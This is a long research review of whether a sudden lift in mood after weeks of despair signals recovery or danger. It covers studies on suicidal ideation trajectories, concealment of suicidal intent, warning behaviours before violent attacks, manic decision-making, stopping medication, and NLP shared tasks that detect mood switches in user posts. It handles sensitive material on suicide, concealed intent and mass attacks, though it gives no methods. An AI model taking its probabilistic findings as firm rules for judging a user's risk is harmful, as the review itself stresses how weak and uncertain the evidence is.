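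The evidence that tracking changes improves prediction is also weaker than the gap between 0.81 and 0.89 suggests. Only nine patients made an attempt, so each accounts for a ninth of the AUC, or 0.11. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would more than erase the gap. The third model also used 72 measurements per patient to predict those nine attempts, although Wang and colleagues used a method that limits overfitting and repeatedly tested the models on patients left out of the fitting.

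When Wang and colleagues added the share of prompts that each patient had ignored (last column of the table), the model based on averages did as well as the one based on changes. Ignored prompts may have been as informative as instability, perhaps because patients stopped answering when they were most distressed. Even the better models were far from precise. Without the share of ignored prompts, the model based on changes caught 57% of the attempts on average, and 39% of the patients it flagged went on to make one.

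### When quick improvement lasts

The best-known evidence for trusting a rapid recovery comes from psychotherapy research. A sudden gain is a large drop in symptoms between consecutive therapy sessions that persists in later ones. In 1999, Tang and DeRubeis described the pattern in depressed patients receiving cognitive behavioural therapy. About two in five had a sudden gain, which typically made up more than half of their total improvement. Eighteen months after treatment, these patients were still less depressed than the others. A 2020 meta-analysis by Shalom and Aderka found that sudden gains were associated with better results across a range of therapies and disorders, at the end of treatment and at follow-up.

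Quick improvement is thus common and often real. But a drop in symptoms counts as a sudden gain only if it lasts through the next few sessions, so a patient who felt wonderful on Monday and terrible by Thursday would not be counted. Nobody can know on the first good evening whether the change is a sudden gain. The studies also measured depression symptoms, which are only indirect evidence about suicide.

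Research on people who have recently been suicidal is more relevant. In *Suicidal ideation trajectories among adults following psychiatric hospitalization*, Saulnier, Ilgen and colleagues (2026) followed 455 adults for six months after a hospital stay for a suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts. Suicidal ideation fell rapidly in 69.5% of them and steadily in another 18%. It stayed high in the remaining 12.5%, who were the most likely to make a non-fatal suicide attempt. This suggests that rapid improvement isn't a specific sign of danger, since most patients showed it and they weren't the group most likely to make such an attempt.

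Galfalvy and colleagues found similar results over a longer period. They assessed 337 depressed adults aged 50 or over at least once a year, for a median of three years, and grouped them by the course of their suicidal ideation. The three groups with substantial ideation started out about equally suicidal.

| Course of suicidal ideation | People | Attempted or died by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Severe throughout | 93 | 25 (27%) |
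| Highly variable | 63 | 9 (14%) |
| Quick to fade | 104 | 6 (6%) |
| Low or absent | 77 | 0 |

People whose suicidal thoughts faded quickly were in much less danger than those whose thoughts persisted, but in more danger than people who had hardly had such thoughts. This is very nearly the pattern we would expect if the false-reassurance claim were true. After adjusting for age, Galfalvy and colleagues estimated that the risk was 5.75 times as high in the persistently severe group as in the quick-to-fade group (confidence interval 2.25 to 14.7).

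The study exaggerates the contrast because the researchers used all of a person's ratings to assign a group, including those made after an attempt. Someone who seemed to recover, made an attempt in the second year and felt dreadful in the third might be placed in the severe group, even though the attempt had followed an improvement. Galfalvy and colleagues accept that this means their analysis is not a true prediction.

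Suicidal thoughts can also return long after they seem to have gone. *Heterogeneity in the Course of Suicidal Ideation* followed 382 people for five years after a first episode of psychosis. Attempts were most frequent in the early years among the 27 whose suicidal thoughts persisted. In another group of 30, eight had suicidal thoughts at admission and none did at the next three yearly assessments. But in the fourth year, 22 of the 29 people assessed had suicidal thoughts.

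### Why the studies disagree

Rufino and colleagues found the highest risk among people who improved fastest, while Saulnier and colleagues and Galfalvy and colleagues found it among people who did not improve. The findings may differ partly because the studies counted different outcomes. Rufino and colleagues counted deaths, Saulnier and colleagues counted only attempts that people survived, and Galfalvy and colleagues' sample had far more attempts than its 13 known or suspected suicides. People who die may be better at hiding their intentions than people who survive an attempt. If so, rapid improvement could indicate a lower risk of nonfatal attempts but a higher risk of death.

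A simpler difference is how long the improvement had to last. Rufino and colleagues' patients needed to look better only until they left hospital. Galfalvy and colleagues counted people as quick to recover only if they had few or no suicidal thoughts at later visits, often a year apart. Anyone who was hiding their thoughts or enjoying a brief respite had far more time to reveal them or relapse, and so no longer count as recovered. An improvement that has lasted for months is therefore much better evidence of recovery than one that began last night.

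The evidence on attempts supports the false-reassurance claim. The evidence on deaths is more limited. Its most direct result supports the heightened-danger claim, but Pirkola and colleagues' figures for the first week after discharge point the other way. No study here supports the no-signal claim well, because in nearly all of them how suicidal thoughts changed over time was related to later harm. When someone has written in despair for three weeks and feels at peace tonight, the most likely explanation is still that they are getting better, but a single evening is too short to confirm it.

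## Why might someone grow calm before acting, and how do clinicians tell this from recovery?

Clinicians have offered at least six explanations for calm or cheerfulness before a suicide. The differences matter in practice because each explanation implies that the person would write something different while calm and be in most danger at a different time.

### An end to wavering

The best-known explanation is relief after a decision: the tiring inner argument about whether to live stops once the person resolves to die.

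The idea that people may grow calm before suicide comes largely from older clinical writing, much of it psychoanalytic, which Pompili, Amador and colleagues (2007) review in *Suicide risk in schizophrenia*. Erwin Ringel called this state an "ominous quiet", in which all of a person's drives have turned towards death. Tähkä held that once people make a final decision to die, they stop sending emotional messages, so those around them stop feeling concerned. Maltsberger observed that empathy no longer reaches severely self-destructive people just before they act. Farberow and colleagues described patients with schizophrenia who were extremely tense and restless, then suddenly went quiet when they decided to kill themselves.

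If Tähkä is right, a nurse who stops worrying about a patient may be reacting to the patient's decision to die. But these writers inferred that decision from a change in behaviour, and they could not confirm it with patients who had died.

Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, interviewed 15 people who had attempted suicide in the previous three months. After deciding to die, 11 had felt anxious, sad and stressed, and only two had felt relief. One woman said her doubts had quieted but were not resolved, and that she was still scared. During the attempt, seven were still torn between living and dying.

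Because the sample was so small, the true share of people who feel relief could be from about 2% to 40%. The researchers also based their questions on a theory that people can act without settling their doubts, which may have influenced the answers. Still, if deciding usually brought calm, more than two people should have mentioned it.

Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024) set out that theory in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*. They argue that people often push their doubts aside instead of resolving them, and that some then become dissociated, or detached from their own feelings. These people may seem "zombie-like" to others rather than upset. Five of the Iranian patients described something similar. Some of the calm that relatives remember may therefore have been numbness. Numbness is hard to tell from peace in a short, flat message.

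Teismann and colleagues also note that people reveal their wavering through words such as "maybe" and "not now". Someone who had decided to die should use these words less, might no longer ask for help, and might say "Everything is sorted". A person who is recovering might speak the same way, because someone who no longer wants to die has also stopped wavering.

### Suicidal thoughts as a source of relief

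A person may also find comfort in the thought of suicide without deciding to act on it. In *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping*, Brüdern, Panitz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 patients admitted to German psychiatric hospitals in a suicidal crisis. Eleven described suicidal thoughts as a relief or an escape, and one compared them to an emergency exit. In *Older adults make sense of their suicidal behavior*, a Swedish interview study, one person remembered the possibility of suicide as a kind of comfort or consolation.

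Preparing for suicide could have a similar effect. Eight patients in Brüdern and colleagues' study had made preparations, which often gave them a sense of control but also strengthened the urge to act. The comfort of suicidal thoughts was temporary, and patients said the thoughts grew more intense over time.

If suicidal thoughts reliably soothe people, momentary assessment should show that mood improves after them. Research teams led by Kleiman, Coppersmith and Kuehn found this pattern, but they analysed only pairs of consecutive questionnaires in which a person reported suicidal thoughts in the first and none in the second.

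Scott and Brown (2025), in *Revisiting the Affect Regulation Model of Suicide Ideation*, tested the idea more fully. They followed 140 adults aged 18 to 35 who had recently been suicidal and were receiving treatment. For 21 days, participants were prompted by phone seven times a day to rate their mood and suicidal thoughts. Participants answered 87% of the prompts, which produced 17,455 observations, typically just over two hours apart.

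When a participant's suicidal thoughts became stronger than usual, they tended to have more negative feelings, such as sadness and anxiety, two hours later, and fewer positive ones, such as happiness and relaxation. Worse mood also led to stronger suicidal thoughts, so Scott and Brown suggest that each may worsen the other. The average effect was small, and most participants showed no clear effect in either direction. But 23 had significantly more negative feelings after stronger suicidal thoughts, and only one had significantly fewer.

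Scott and Brown then applied the earlier teams' method to their own data, which left 223 pairs of questionnaires from 56 people, or 2.56% of the observations. The result reversed, with negative feelings now falling by about eight points on a 100-point scale and positive feelings rising by about as much.

The reversal shows how much the earlier result depended on which observations the researchers chose. They included only pairs of observations in which suicidal thoughts had just stopped. Mood and suicidal thoughts tend to improve together, so mood would look better in these pairs even if the thoughts had brought no relief. Coppersmith's team had found the same contradiction. Their selected pairs showed relief, but their full data showed worse mood four hours after suicidal thoughts.

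*Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* (Porras-Segovia, Pérez-Balaguer and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the close link between low mood and suicidal thoughts in 99 high-risk outpatients over six months, but did not test which came first.

Brüdern and colleagues' patients may still have described their experience correctly. Prompts two hours apart could easily miss relief that lasts ten minutes. Scott and Brown also think suicidal thoughts may soothe some people and not others, and that even rare moments of relief could be powerful enough to keep the thoughts coming back. They warn that their results don't firmly reject the idea that suicidal thoughts can bring relief.

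Their results are even weaker evidence about relief after a decision, because thinking about suicide differs from deciding on it. The questions covered the wish to live, the wish to die, the desire to die by suicide, and whether the person had thought about killing themselves, but not whether they had decided to. Someone can think about suicide every day for years while still undecided, and those thoughts are part of the painful conflict that a decision would end. So thinking about suicide could make people feel worse even if deciding on it made them feel better.

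Scott and Brown acknowledge that intent or planning may bring more relief than milder thoughts. They doubt that this explains their result, because Coppersmith's team found a similar result with questions that included intent. But intent can come and go, so a high intent score one afternoon doesn't show that a person has stopped wavering.

A user who found comfort in suicidal thoughts might write, "It helps to know I could always leave." We would expect this comfort to come and go throughout the three weeks of despair, so it would not explain why the user became peaceful on one particular evening.

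### Energy that returns before mood

*Are Patients With Depression at Heightened Risk of Suicide* quotes Kraepelin, who thought that patients whose energy returned before their mood improved made suicide attempts they had previously lacked the will to make.

Joiner, Pettit and Rudd (2004), in *Is There a Window of Heightened Suicide Risk if Patients Gain Energy*, examined this directly in 109 suicidal young adults. Among those who were substantially depressed at the start, they compared people whose energy was rising while their depression continued with the others, looking at how suicidal each group was a month later. They concluded that people who recover only partly, in whatever way, may have been more ill to begin with, and that this may explain their higher risk. If so, the extra energy does not itself cause that risk. The study was too small and too short to test whether rising energy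 leads to deaths.

Even if the energy theory is right, it explains only why someone might act during recovery. It assumes their mood is still low, so it doesn't explain why a user would write "I feel at peace now." A user who fits the theory might write that they have cleaned the flat and answered a month of letters but still see no future. If the theory is right, an assistant would be wrong to take that activity as proof of recovery.

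### Mood cycling

In 1988, Schweizer and colleagues proposed, based on the two patients described earlier, that mood cycling was a better explanation than returning energy. They advised clinicians to watch for a history of hypomania and for bipolar II disorder, in which people have hypomania and depression but not full mania. The two cases show that this sequence can happen, but not how common it is.

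Hypomania should look more like elation than peace. The user might write long messages at four in the morning, full of new plans, and say that they hardly need sleep. Rash decisions are a danger while the mood is high, but the suicides in Schweizer and colleagues' cases came after the mood had collapsed. Someone could truthfully say during the high that they do not want to die, and be in serious danger a few days later.

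Low mood and agitated energy can also occur together, in what psychiatrists call a mixed state. *Lethal Suicide Deniers* (Abrams, Badre and Compton, Psychiatric Times, 2025) describes patients in this state who deny being sad because they feel something closer to chaotic, painful energy. A user who wrote "I'm not depressed any more" could mean it and still be suffering severely.

### Deliberate concealment

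A person may also act calm to mislead others. In *Sudden Improvement Among High-Risk Suicidal Patients* (2009), the forensic psychiatrists Robert Simon and Thomas Gutheil write that a patient who is determined to die may see hospital staff as the enemy. They also list reasons for a false improvement that need not involve a plan to die, such as wanting to go home, wanting to drink or take drugs again, or refusing to accept that one is ill.

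People also hide distress outside hospital. In Brüdern and colleagues' study, 11 of the 12 patients had suppressed or concealed painful emotions, and one recalled a friend saying they seemed happy. Some patients hid suicidal thoughts to avoid a hospital stay.

Someone can be truly calm and still hide the reason. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* (Gibbons, 2024) describes a composite case of a man who secretly prepared for his death over several months. Those close to him thought he was in a better mood than he had been for a long time, and that mood may have been real even though he was deliberately hiding his preparations.

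The Psychiatric Times article distinguishes people who deceive in this way from patients who were telling the truth when they denied suicidal thoughts. It describes a prisoner who denied being suicidal at more than 60 checks over 30 days, then died shortly after his lawyer phoned with bad news. According to the article, his denials were probably accurate. By the same reasoning, some people who seem to recover before a suicide really had improved, and then something new went wrong.

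People can also pretend to be worse than they are. *"Faking Good" and "Faking Bad"*, a letter replying to Simon and Gutheil, points out that some people feign suicidality to get into hospital, for example because they are homeless. They seem to improve later because they have stopped pretending.

A user who wanted an assistant to stop asking questions would probably send a short, cheerful message with little detail. But many recovering people write that way too, and a user who was carefully deceiving the assistant could easily add a false detail, such as having slept well.

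### Alcohol and drugs

Six of Brüdern and colleagues' patients had used alcohol, drugs or medication to dull painful emotions, and four had used them to dull suicidal thoughts. The relief came quickly, but patients often said that once it wore off, they had less control over the thoughts, which returned more strongly.

An honest reassurance can also stop being true once the person is intoxicated. The Psychiatric Times article describes people who can manage their distress while sober but then drink after an assessment and act impulsively. By contrast, Simon and Gutheil report that detoxification can rapidly reduce a high risk of suicide, and that the benefit lasts if the patient stays abstinent. Calm is therefore more reassuring in someone who has just stopped drinking than in someone who has just started.

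This kind of calm is probably brief, and the despair is likely to return by morning. The user may mention having a drink, or their spelling may get worse over the evening.

### How long people wait after deciding

Relief after a decision can be a warning sign only if someone has time to notice it. Teismann and colleagues cite studies in which up to 48% of people who had attempted suicide reported less than ten minutes between deciding and acting. The Psychiatric Times article gives 47.6%, but for people who took ten minutes or less from their first *thought* of suicide to acting. These intervals are different, because someone may think about suicide for years before deciding. The figures may come from the same study, described in two ways, since they are so close.

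Other research also suggests that attempts often follow quickly. Twelve of Qaderi-Bagajan and colleagues' 15 patients described a sudden decision. *Antecedents, reasons for, and consequences of suicide attempts* (2024), a study of 89 soldiers in hospital after an attempt, found that the latest suicidal thoughts had usually begun shortly before the attempt. When people act this fast, there is no calm period to notice, and an assistant might see only a despairing or ordinary message before the user stops writing.

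All these figures come from people who survived, and Qaderi-Bagajan and colleagues accept that those who die may decide less suddenly. Gibbons divides deaths by suicide into impulsive and premeditated ones. Bereaved Dutch parents described better moods that began at least a day before the death. If a decision caused those moods, these young people must have decided well in advance.

Relief after deciding on suicide could explain calm only among people who wait before acting. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people wait. *The forever decision* (2024), an interview study with survivors, notes that little is known about when in a suicidal crisis people plan and prepare.

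### Markers of real and feigned improvement

Simon and Gutheil give the most detailed guidance on telling real from feigned improvement, but they admit that no body of evidence can fully guide the clinician. They draw on clinical experience and on their work as expert witnesses in malpractice cases. Such cases usually reach court because something went wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often the same markers appear in patients who recover.

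Real improvement, even when it is quick, develops through changes in sleep, appetite, symptoms and behaviour, whereas feigned improvement usually arrives suddenly while the core symptoms of the illness stay the same.

| Marker | Real improvement | Feigned improvement | Could it appear in text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Builds up, even if quickly | Sudden and unexpected | Yes, if the user writes often enough |
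| Sleep and appetite | Improve | Remain disturbed | Only if the user reports them truthfully |
| Social contact | Patient joins in and is visible on the ward | Patient stays alone or keeps contact superficial | Partly, through mentions of friends and activities |
| Treatment | Patient follows it | Patient is grudging or confrontational | Partly, through comments on medicines and appointments |
| Relatives | Patient lets staff speak to them | Patient refuses | Partly, if the user objects to involving anyone |
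| Appearance and gaze | Not described | Poor hygiene, averted eyes | No |
| Other observers | Several people confirm the change | Doctor sees a smile, other staff hear despair | No, unless the user gives conflicting accounts |

The markers are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Simon and Gutheil also say that a patient feigning improvement may take medicines as prescribed, stop isolating themselves and take part in group therapy. These are signs of real improvement too, so checking for them might expose only a clumsy performance. They concede that real and feigned improvement are occasionally impossible to tell apart.

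A more basic gap is that Simon and Gutheil's markers only separate real improvement from feigned improvement. Simon and Gutheil recognize that a person may also be truly calm because they have decided to die, but the markers don't cover this case because the relief is real. The person might sleep better and eat more, in which case the best-known markers of recovery would be misleading.

The Kriseninterventionszentrum, a crisis centre in Vienna, advises concern when someone who has clearly stated an intention to die suddenly seems calmer although their circumstances have not changed. This may be visible in a chat, because the user may have spent weeks describing the debt or divorce behind their despair. But depression can lift while the debt remains, especially when a treatment starts to work. Calm without an apparent explanation is a reason to be curious, but only weak evidence of danger.

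How a person talks about the future may also help tell the two apart. Relatives told Hofmann and Wagner that some of the men who died had said they would not grow old, or that their parents should not expect grandchildren. Such remarks can appear in text, and they fit poorly with a claim to be feeling better. A recovering person is more likely to mention next month as if they expect to be there.

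Nearly every marker in the table is also hard for an assistant to check, because in a chat the user supplies both the claim and the evidence for it. Simon and Gutheil value behaviour because it often contradicts what a deceptive patient says. A patient who claims to be sleeping well cannot easily hide a sleepless night from the night staff, and Simon and Gutheil describe the ward team as having "a thousand eyes".

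Relatives can sometimes tell ward staff what a patient conceals. Simon and Gutheil cite an estimate that about 25% of patients at risk of suicide deny suicidal thoughts to the clinician but admit them to their families. They add that a clinician can listen to relatives without revealing anything confidential, even when the patient has refused permission to speak to them. An AI assistant can't consult a user's relatives. A user's refusal to involve anyone is also less informative than a patient's, because many people turn to AI to avoid burdening their family.

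Text captures the pace of change better than it captures the other markers, because every message has a date. But the assistant sees the user only when they choose to write. Someone who recovers gradually over five days, but writes only on the first and last, will seem to have changed suddenly.

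## Does a lift in mood precede other irreversible acts?

If making a decision brings relief, people who decide on irreversible acts other than suicide should feel it too. Someone who has resolved to attack a colleague, for example, has also stopped wavering and might seem calmer. Researchers have barely looked for this, and the few records of calm before violence are anecdotal. The dangers of mania and of stopping treatment are better understood, but in both cases the good mood comes before the harmful decision rather than after it.

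### Warning behaviours before violence

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is likely to carry out a planned attack. In 2012 the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and three co-authors proposed eight "warning behaviours" to guide it, in *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment*. These are recent changes in what a person does, so they are more like warning signs for suicide than risk factors for it.

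In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) surveyed 257 adults in the United States and Canada who had threatened someone with violence. They compared the 133 who later committed or attempted a violent act with the 124 who did not. The percentages and likelihood ratios below come from the counts in each group.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Violent | Not violent | Likelihood ratio |
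|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | 68% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as like earlier attackers | 62% | 16% | 3.8 |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, as a test of one's ability | 62% | 15% | 4.1 |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% | 3.8 |
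| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intention | 61% | 14% | 4.4 |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave only violence | 61% | 19% | 3.3 |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target in person or in writing | 83% | 73% | 1.1 |

None of the eight is a lift in mood. "Energy burst" sounds closest, but it refers to activity, so a person could show one while still miserable. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services reproduces the original definition, which covers any increase in activities related to the target, usually in the days or weeks before an attack, even if each activity is innocuous.

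Last-resort thinking is closer to a settled decision, because the person has come to believe that violence is the only option left. But the definition describes increasing distress. If that definition is accurate, people who resolve to attack someone become more desperate as their options narrow, instead of feeling relieved once they have decided.

In the survey, last-resort thinking was correlated with planning among people who became violent (0.48), but only barely among those who did not (0.15). Desperation was therefore more worrying when the person was also making preparations.

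The likelihood ratios are probably too high. Participants were paid online workers who described their own past behaviour, and they knew whether they had gone on to be violent. Anyone who carelessly ticked "yes" throughout would have reported both violence and many warning behaviours. Almond and colleagues removed 88 people who gave inconsistent answers to a repeated question, but that check would not catch everyone. The violence also ranged from shoving to attempted or actual homicide, so the ratios may not apply to the rare, deadly attacks that threat assessors most want to prevent.

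Earlier comparisons give some support to the scheme. In one that Almond and colleagues describe, terrorist attackers showed energy bursts and last-resort thinking more often, and made direct threats less often, than non-violent people who had come to the authorities' attention. Energy bursts were more common among attackers in one later study and less common in another.

### Calm before an attack

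In theory, a person carrying out a planned attack might look calm. Forensic psychologists distinguish affective violence, which follows anger or fear and comes with visible signs such as flushed skin and fast breathing, from predatory violence, which is planned and comes with few such signs. But composure during an attack is different from sudden improvement, since the person may have looked composed for months.

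The best evidence on whether attackers seem to improve beforehand comes from the U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), which covers 180 people who carried out attacks in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Investigators found that 69 of them had changed their behaviour in the five years before the attack, including 28 who became withdrawn, 19 who became depressed or more depressed and 17 who became angrier. Only five of the 180 (3%) had changed in a way that others saw as positive, such as becoming nicer, getting better grades or growing "inexplicably" more mellow.

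One of the five was a 28-year-old veteran who killed 12 people at a bar in 2018. For years his friends and family had seen him become angrier and more withdrawn. More recently, one friend had noticed that he seemed less aggressive and more mellow.

This evidence has the same weakness as the stories that made doctors wary of recovery from depression, because a Secret Service study of attackers leaves out angry men who mellow and never hurt anyone. Some of the five may also have been truly improving, since the change could have happened years before the attack, and one of the examples is joining a recovery group. The 3% figure is probably an underestimate, though, because the investigators used only publicly available information, and journalists and police officers are less likely to record a pleasant week than a threat.

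Other databases can't fill the gap because they have no category for calm. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) studied 175 mass shooters, selected because they had shown warning signs, and recorded anger or aggression in 74%, suicidal ideation in 55% and sadness or depression in 51%. The Violence Project's *Mass Shooter Database* lists agitation in 50% of shooters, isolation in 45%, depressed mood in 40% and mood swings in 35%. A mood swing could include a good spell, but the figure doesn't show how many did. These numbers show that visible distress is common before such attacks, but not that calm is rare.

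Even a well-documented calm before an attack would be hard to interpret, because many attackers are also suicidal. CBS News reported in *The Secret Service analyzed 173 mass casualty attacks* that nearly a quarter of the attackers in the Secret Service study had made "final communications" such as suicide notes or goodbye phone calls. Any calm they felt might have come from a decision to die. A user who starts saying goodbye could therefore also be a danger to someone else, particularly if their earlier messages were full of anger at one person.

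### Decisions made while mood is high

In hypomania and mania, the good mood can itself cause the harm. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists excessive involvement in activities likely to have painful consequences as a symptom of both conditions, with buying sprees, sexual indiscretions and foolish business investments as examples. Giving up a secure job or leaving a partner can be equally hard to undo. The person need not have hidden or planned anything beforehand, because their confidence makes a risky idea look like a good one.

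The manual's definitions also make it hard to study how often people make such decisions. Reckless behaviour counts towards the diagnosis, so finding a lot of it among people with the diagnosis proves little about what elevated mood does. Comparisons between hypomania and mania have a similar problem. An episode that seriously impairs someone's work or social life is by definition mania, so a ruinous decision can change the diagnosis from hypomania to mania.

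A better study would follow the same people through high and ordinary periods and count large purchases, resignations and separations in each, but such evidence is scarce. Most of what clinicians know comes from case descriptions and patients' recollections, and patients are more likely to remember an investment that failed than one that paid off. It is reasonable to believe that mania leads to bad decisions, since impaired judgement is prominent in clinical accounts of it, but there is no reliable figure for how often a hypomanic spell ends in a lasting loss.

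The act can also cause the lift in mood. Someone who has finally left a job they hated may reasonably be elated for a week. An assistant that treated every happy resignation as hypomania would insult users and usually be wrong.

Sleep is a better clue than happiness, because a person in a high mood often needs very little of it. An assistant should wonder about a user's plans if they write "I haven't felt this good in years" after three hours' sleep, but not if they write it after eight.

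The financial and personal damage can also outlast the elevated mood. The return of depression is the dangerous point in mood cycling, and by then the person may have debts and no job.

### Stopping treatment because one feels better

People who feel well have a reason to stop taking medicine, and sometimes they are right to. Lewis, Marston and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of stopping in *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, a trial of 478 patients in British general practices. All had been taking an antidepressant long term and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half stayed on their antidepressant and half gradually switched to a placebo. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was in which group.

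Within a year, 56% of those who stopped taking their tablets had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued. Stopping led to about one extra relapse for every six people. This is a substantial risk, but 44% of those who stopped stayed well for the year. In both groups, feeling better was a poor guide to whether people would relapse.

The trial may slightly overestimate the harm of stopping, because withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety and poor sleep can look like returning depression. But its patients reduced their dose slowly and under supervision, so someone who feels wonderful and stops abruptly on their own could do worse.

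Geddes, Burgess and colleagues (2004) pooled five randomised trials in *Long-term lithium therapy for bipolar disorder*. About 60% of patients on placebo relapsed, compared with 40% of those on lithium, a drug that steadies mood. Suppes, Baldessarini and colleagues (1991) reviewed studies of 257 patients who had stopped lithium in *Risk of recurrence following discontinuation of lithium treatment in bipolar disorder*. More than half of the new episodes began within ten weeks of stopping. These patients were not randomly assigned to stop, so some may have stopped because an episode was already starting. An early manic episode can make a person feel that they no longer need treatment.

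All three studies measured relapse, and most relapses do not lead to suicide. The studies also began with people who had stopped their medication or were willing to, so they don't show how often a sudden improvement makes someone stop. A user who feels better may also give up protection that drug trials don't cover, for example by cancelling a therapy appointment or telling a sister who calls every evening that she no longer needs to.

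### Whether the mood or the decision came first

An assistant needs different information depending on how the good mood and the decision are connected.

If calm is a sign that a user has already made a decision, the assistant should ask about the decision. Suppose a user has written angrily about a former manager for a month and then says, "I'm not angry any more. It'll all be over on Friday." The assistant can naturally reply, "What's happening on Friday?" The user may have an employment tribunal that day. The month of anger and the unexplained date justify the question, since almost no evidence supports treating calm alone as a sign that someone is about to attack.

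When a high mood may be causing a bad decision, the user often isn't hiding anything. They might write, "Three hours' sleep a night all week and I feel amazing. I'm resigning tomorrow and putting my savings into a café." If the assistant asked whether they intend to kill themselves, they might honestly say no, and the immediate danger would remain. The assistant would learn more by asking, "Have you had spells like this before, and how did the plans you made in them turn out?" It could also ask whether the resignation could wait a week. A sound plan will usually still be sound a week later, and the delay may give someone who knows the user time to notice the change.

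Feeling better can also lead people to stop a treatment that protects them, as when a user writes, "I'm myself again, so I stopped my tablets on Sunday." The improvement may be entirely real, but stopping the tablets could still be risky. Rather than question the improvement, the assistant could ask, "Does the person who prescribed them know?" A prescriber can advise on whether to restart and how to come off the medicine safely. The danger may be weeks or months away, so a second cheerful message on Wednesday doesn't show that stopping was safe.

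A lift in mood can be connected to suicide in all three ways. If deciding to die brings relief, calm would be a sign of that decision. Hypomania can cause rash choices and then give way to depression. Others may also stop protecting a patient who looks well, as Bleuler warned. A user who writes "I feel at peace now" after three weeks of despair could be in any of these situations, or could be recovering.

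Asking only about suicide would therefore miss some of the danger. A user who truthfully said they had no thoughts of killing themselves might not think to mention that they had stopped taking lithium two weeks ago. They probably would mention it if the assistant also asked what had changed.

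## What can a model see of a change in mood?

A reader can recognize "I feel at peace now" as a change only if they know how the person sounded before. Researchers in language technology have studied this comparison using programs that process one person's online forum posts in order and mark where the mood changes.

### Baselines, switches and escalations

The data is a timeline of one person's posts over a few weeks, in order. A human or program works out the person's usual mood, or baseline, and labels each new post relative to it. Annotators following the guidelines in *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts* (2023) look for changes "compared to the recent past", so the same cheerful post may be a change in one timeline but not in another.

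*Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) defines two kinds of change in mood. A switch is a sudden shift from negative to positive, or the reverse. An escalation is a gradual move from a neutral or mild mood to a more strongly positive or negative one. In one example of a switch towards improvement, a person complains of yet another useless day, then announces that they have got the job they were waiting to hear about.

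A good program would therefore mark the peaceful message as a switch in versions A and B, where it follows three weeks of despair, and ignore it in version C, where the user was only planning a house move. But it would give A and B the same label, because "switch" describes the speed and direction of the mood change, not its cause.

These definitions became a standard test through CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology that runs "shared tasks", competitions in which teams work on the same data. *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022) used them to identify when a person's mood departs from their baseline. The 2026 competition, described in *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026), kept the labels "switch" and "escalation" but changed their definitions. A switch is now a substantial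 and sudden change in wellbeing between two consecutive posts, according to *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). An escalation is now a gradual intensification of mood over several posts in a row.

According to *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina, 2026), a change is "substantial", and counts as a switch, if the wellbeing scores of two consecutive posts differ by more than 2. The scores derive from the Global Assessment of Functioning, a scale clinicians use to rate how well someone is coping.

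This rule is clearer than the old one, but it compares each post with the one before it, not with weeks of history. If three posts in a row scored 3, 5 and 7, neither step would count as a switch, although the person had gone from doing badly to doing well. The rule also doesn't account for the time between posts. Two consecutive posts may be an hour apart or ten days apart, and only the first gap would fit an overnight change.

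### How well people and programs find switches

Even people find switches hard to spot. For the original dataset, three trained annotators read 500 timelines (18,702 posts) from TalkLife, a peer-support network. Among posts that at least one annotator assigned to a switch, all three agreed on only 8%, and at least two agreed on 30%. For escalations, the figures were 19% and 50%. The only native English speaker of the three marked almost twice as many switches as the others, often by noticing very subtle changes.

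Tsakalidis and colleagues treated a label as correct if two of the three annotators agreed. By that standard, 885 posts were part of a switch, fewer than 5% of the total. Switches are probably even rarer in ordinary chats, because the researchers chose periods when a person's posting frequency had changed, and mood changes were unusually frequent in those periods.

The usual score for a program on this task is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to a switch. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of switch posts that the program flags. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a program scores well only if both are high. In the 2022 competition, the best team's program missed about seven in ten switch posts (31% recall) and about half of its flags were wrong (49% precision), giving it an F1 of 0.38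 for switches.

| Best system in each 2022 study | F1 for switches | F1 for escalations |
|---|---|---|
| TalkLife study | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| CLPsych competition (Reddit) | 0.38 | 0.66 |

In 2026 the best of 18 teams reached a combined macro F1 of 0.60. The organisers scored switches and escalations separately and gave them equal weight. The combined score is the average of 0.64, calculated on all posts pooled together, and 0.56, the mean of the scores for each timeline. The 2022 winner's pooled scores for the two labels average 0.52, so programs seem to have improved, although the data and definitions also changed.

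The combined score can hide poor performance on switches, since 0.80 on escalations and 0.40 on switches would also average 0.60. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (*CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, 2026) came fourth with 0.572 and found escalations easier to predict in all their submissions. Buyanov and colleagues, who came 15th, scored half as well on switches as on escalations. They suspect that particular words signal an escalation, whereas a switch depends on a wellbeing score that the program isn't given directly.

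Escalations may also have been easier to detect because Ziaei Bideh and colleagues' final system used posts written after the one it was judging, which it did not do for switches. With that and other changes, its F1 for escalations rose from 0.585 to 0.714. A live assistant replying to a peaceful message has no later messages to use.

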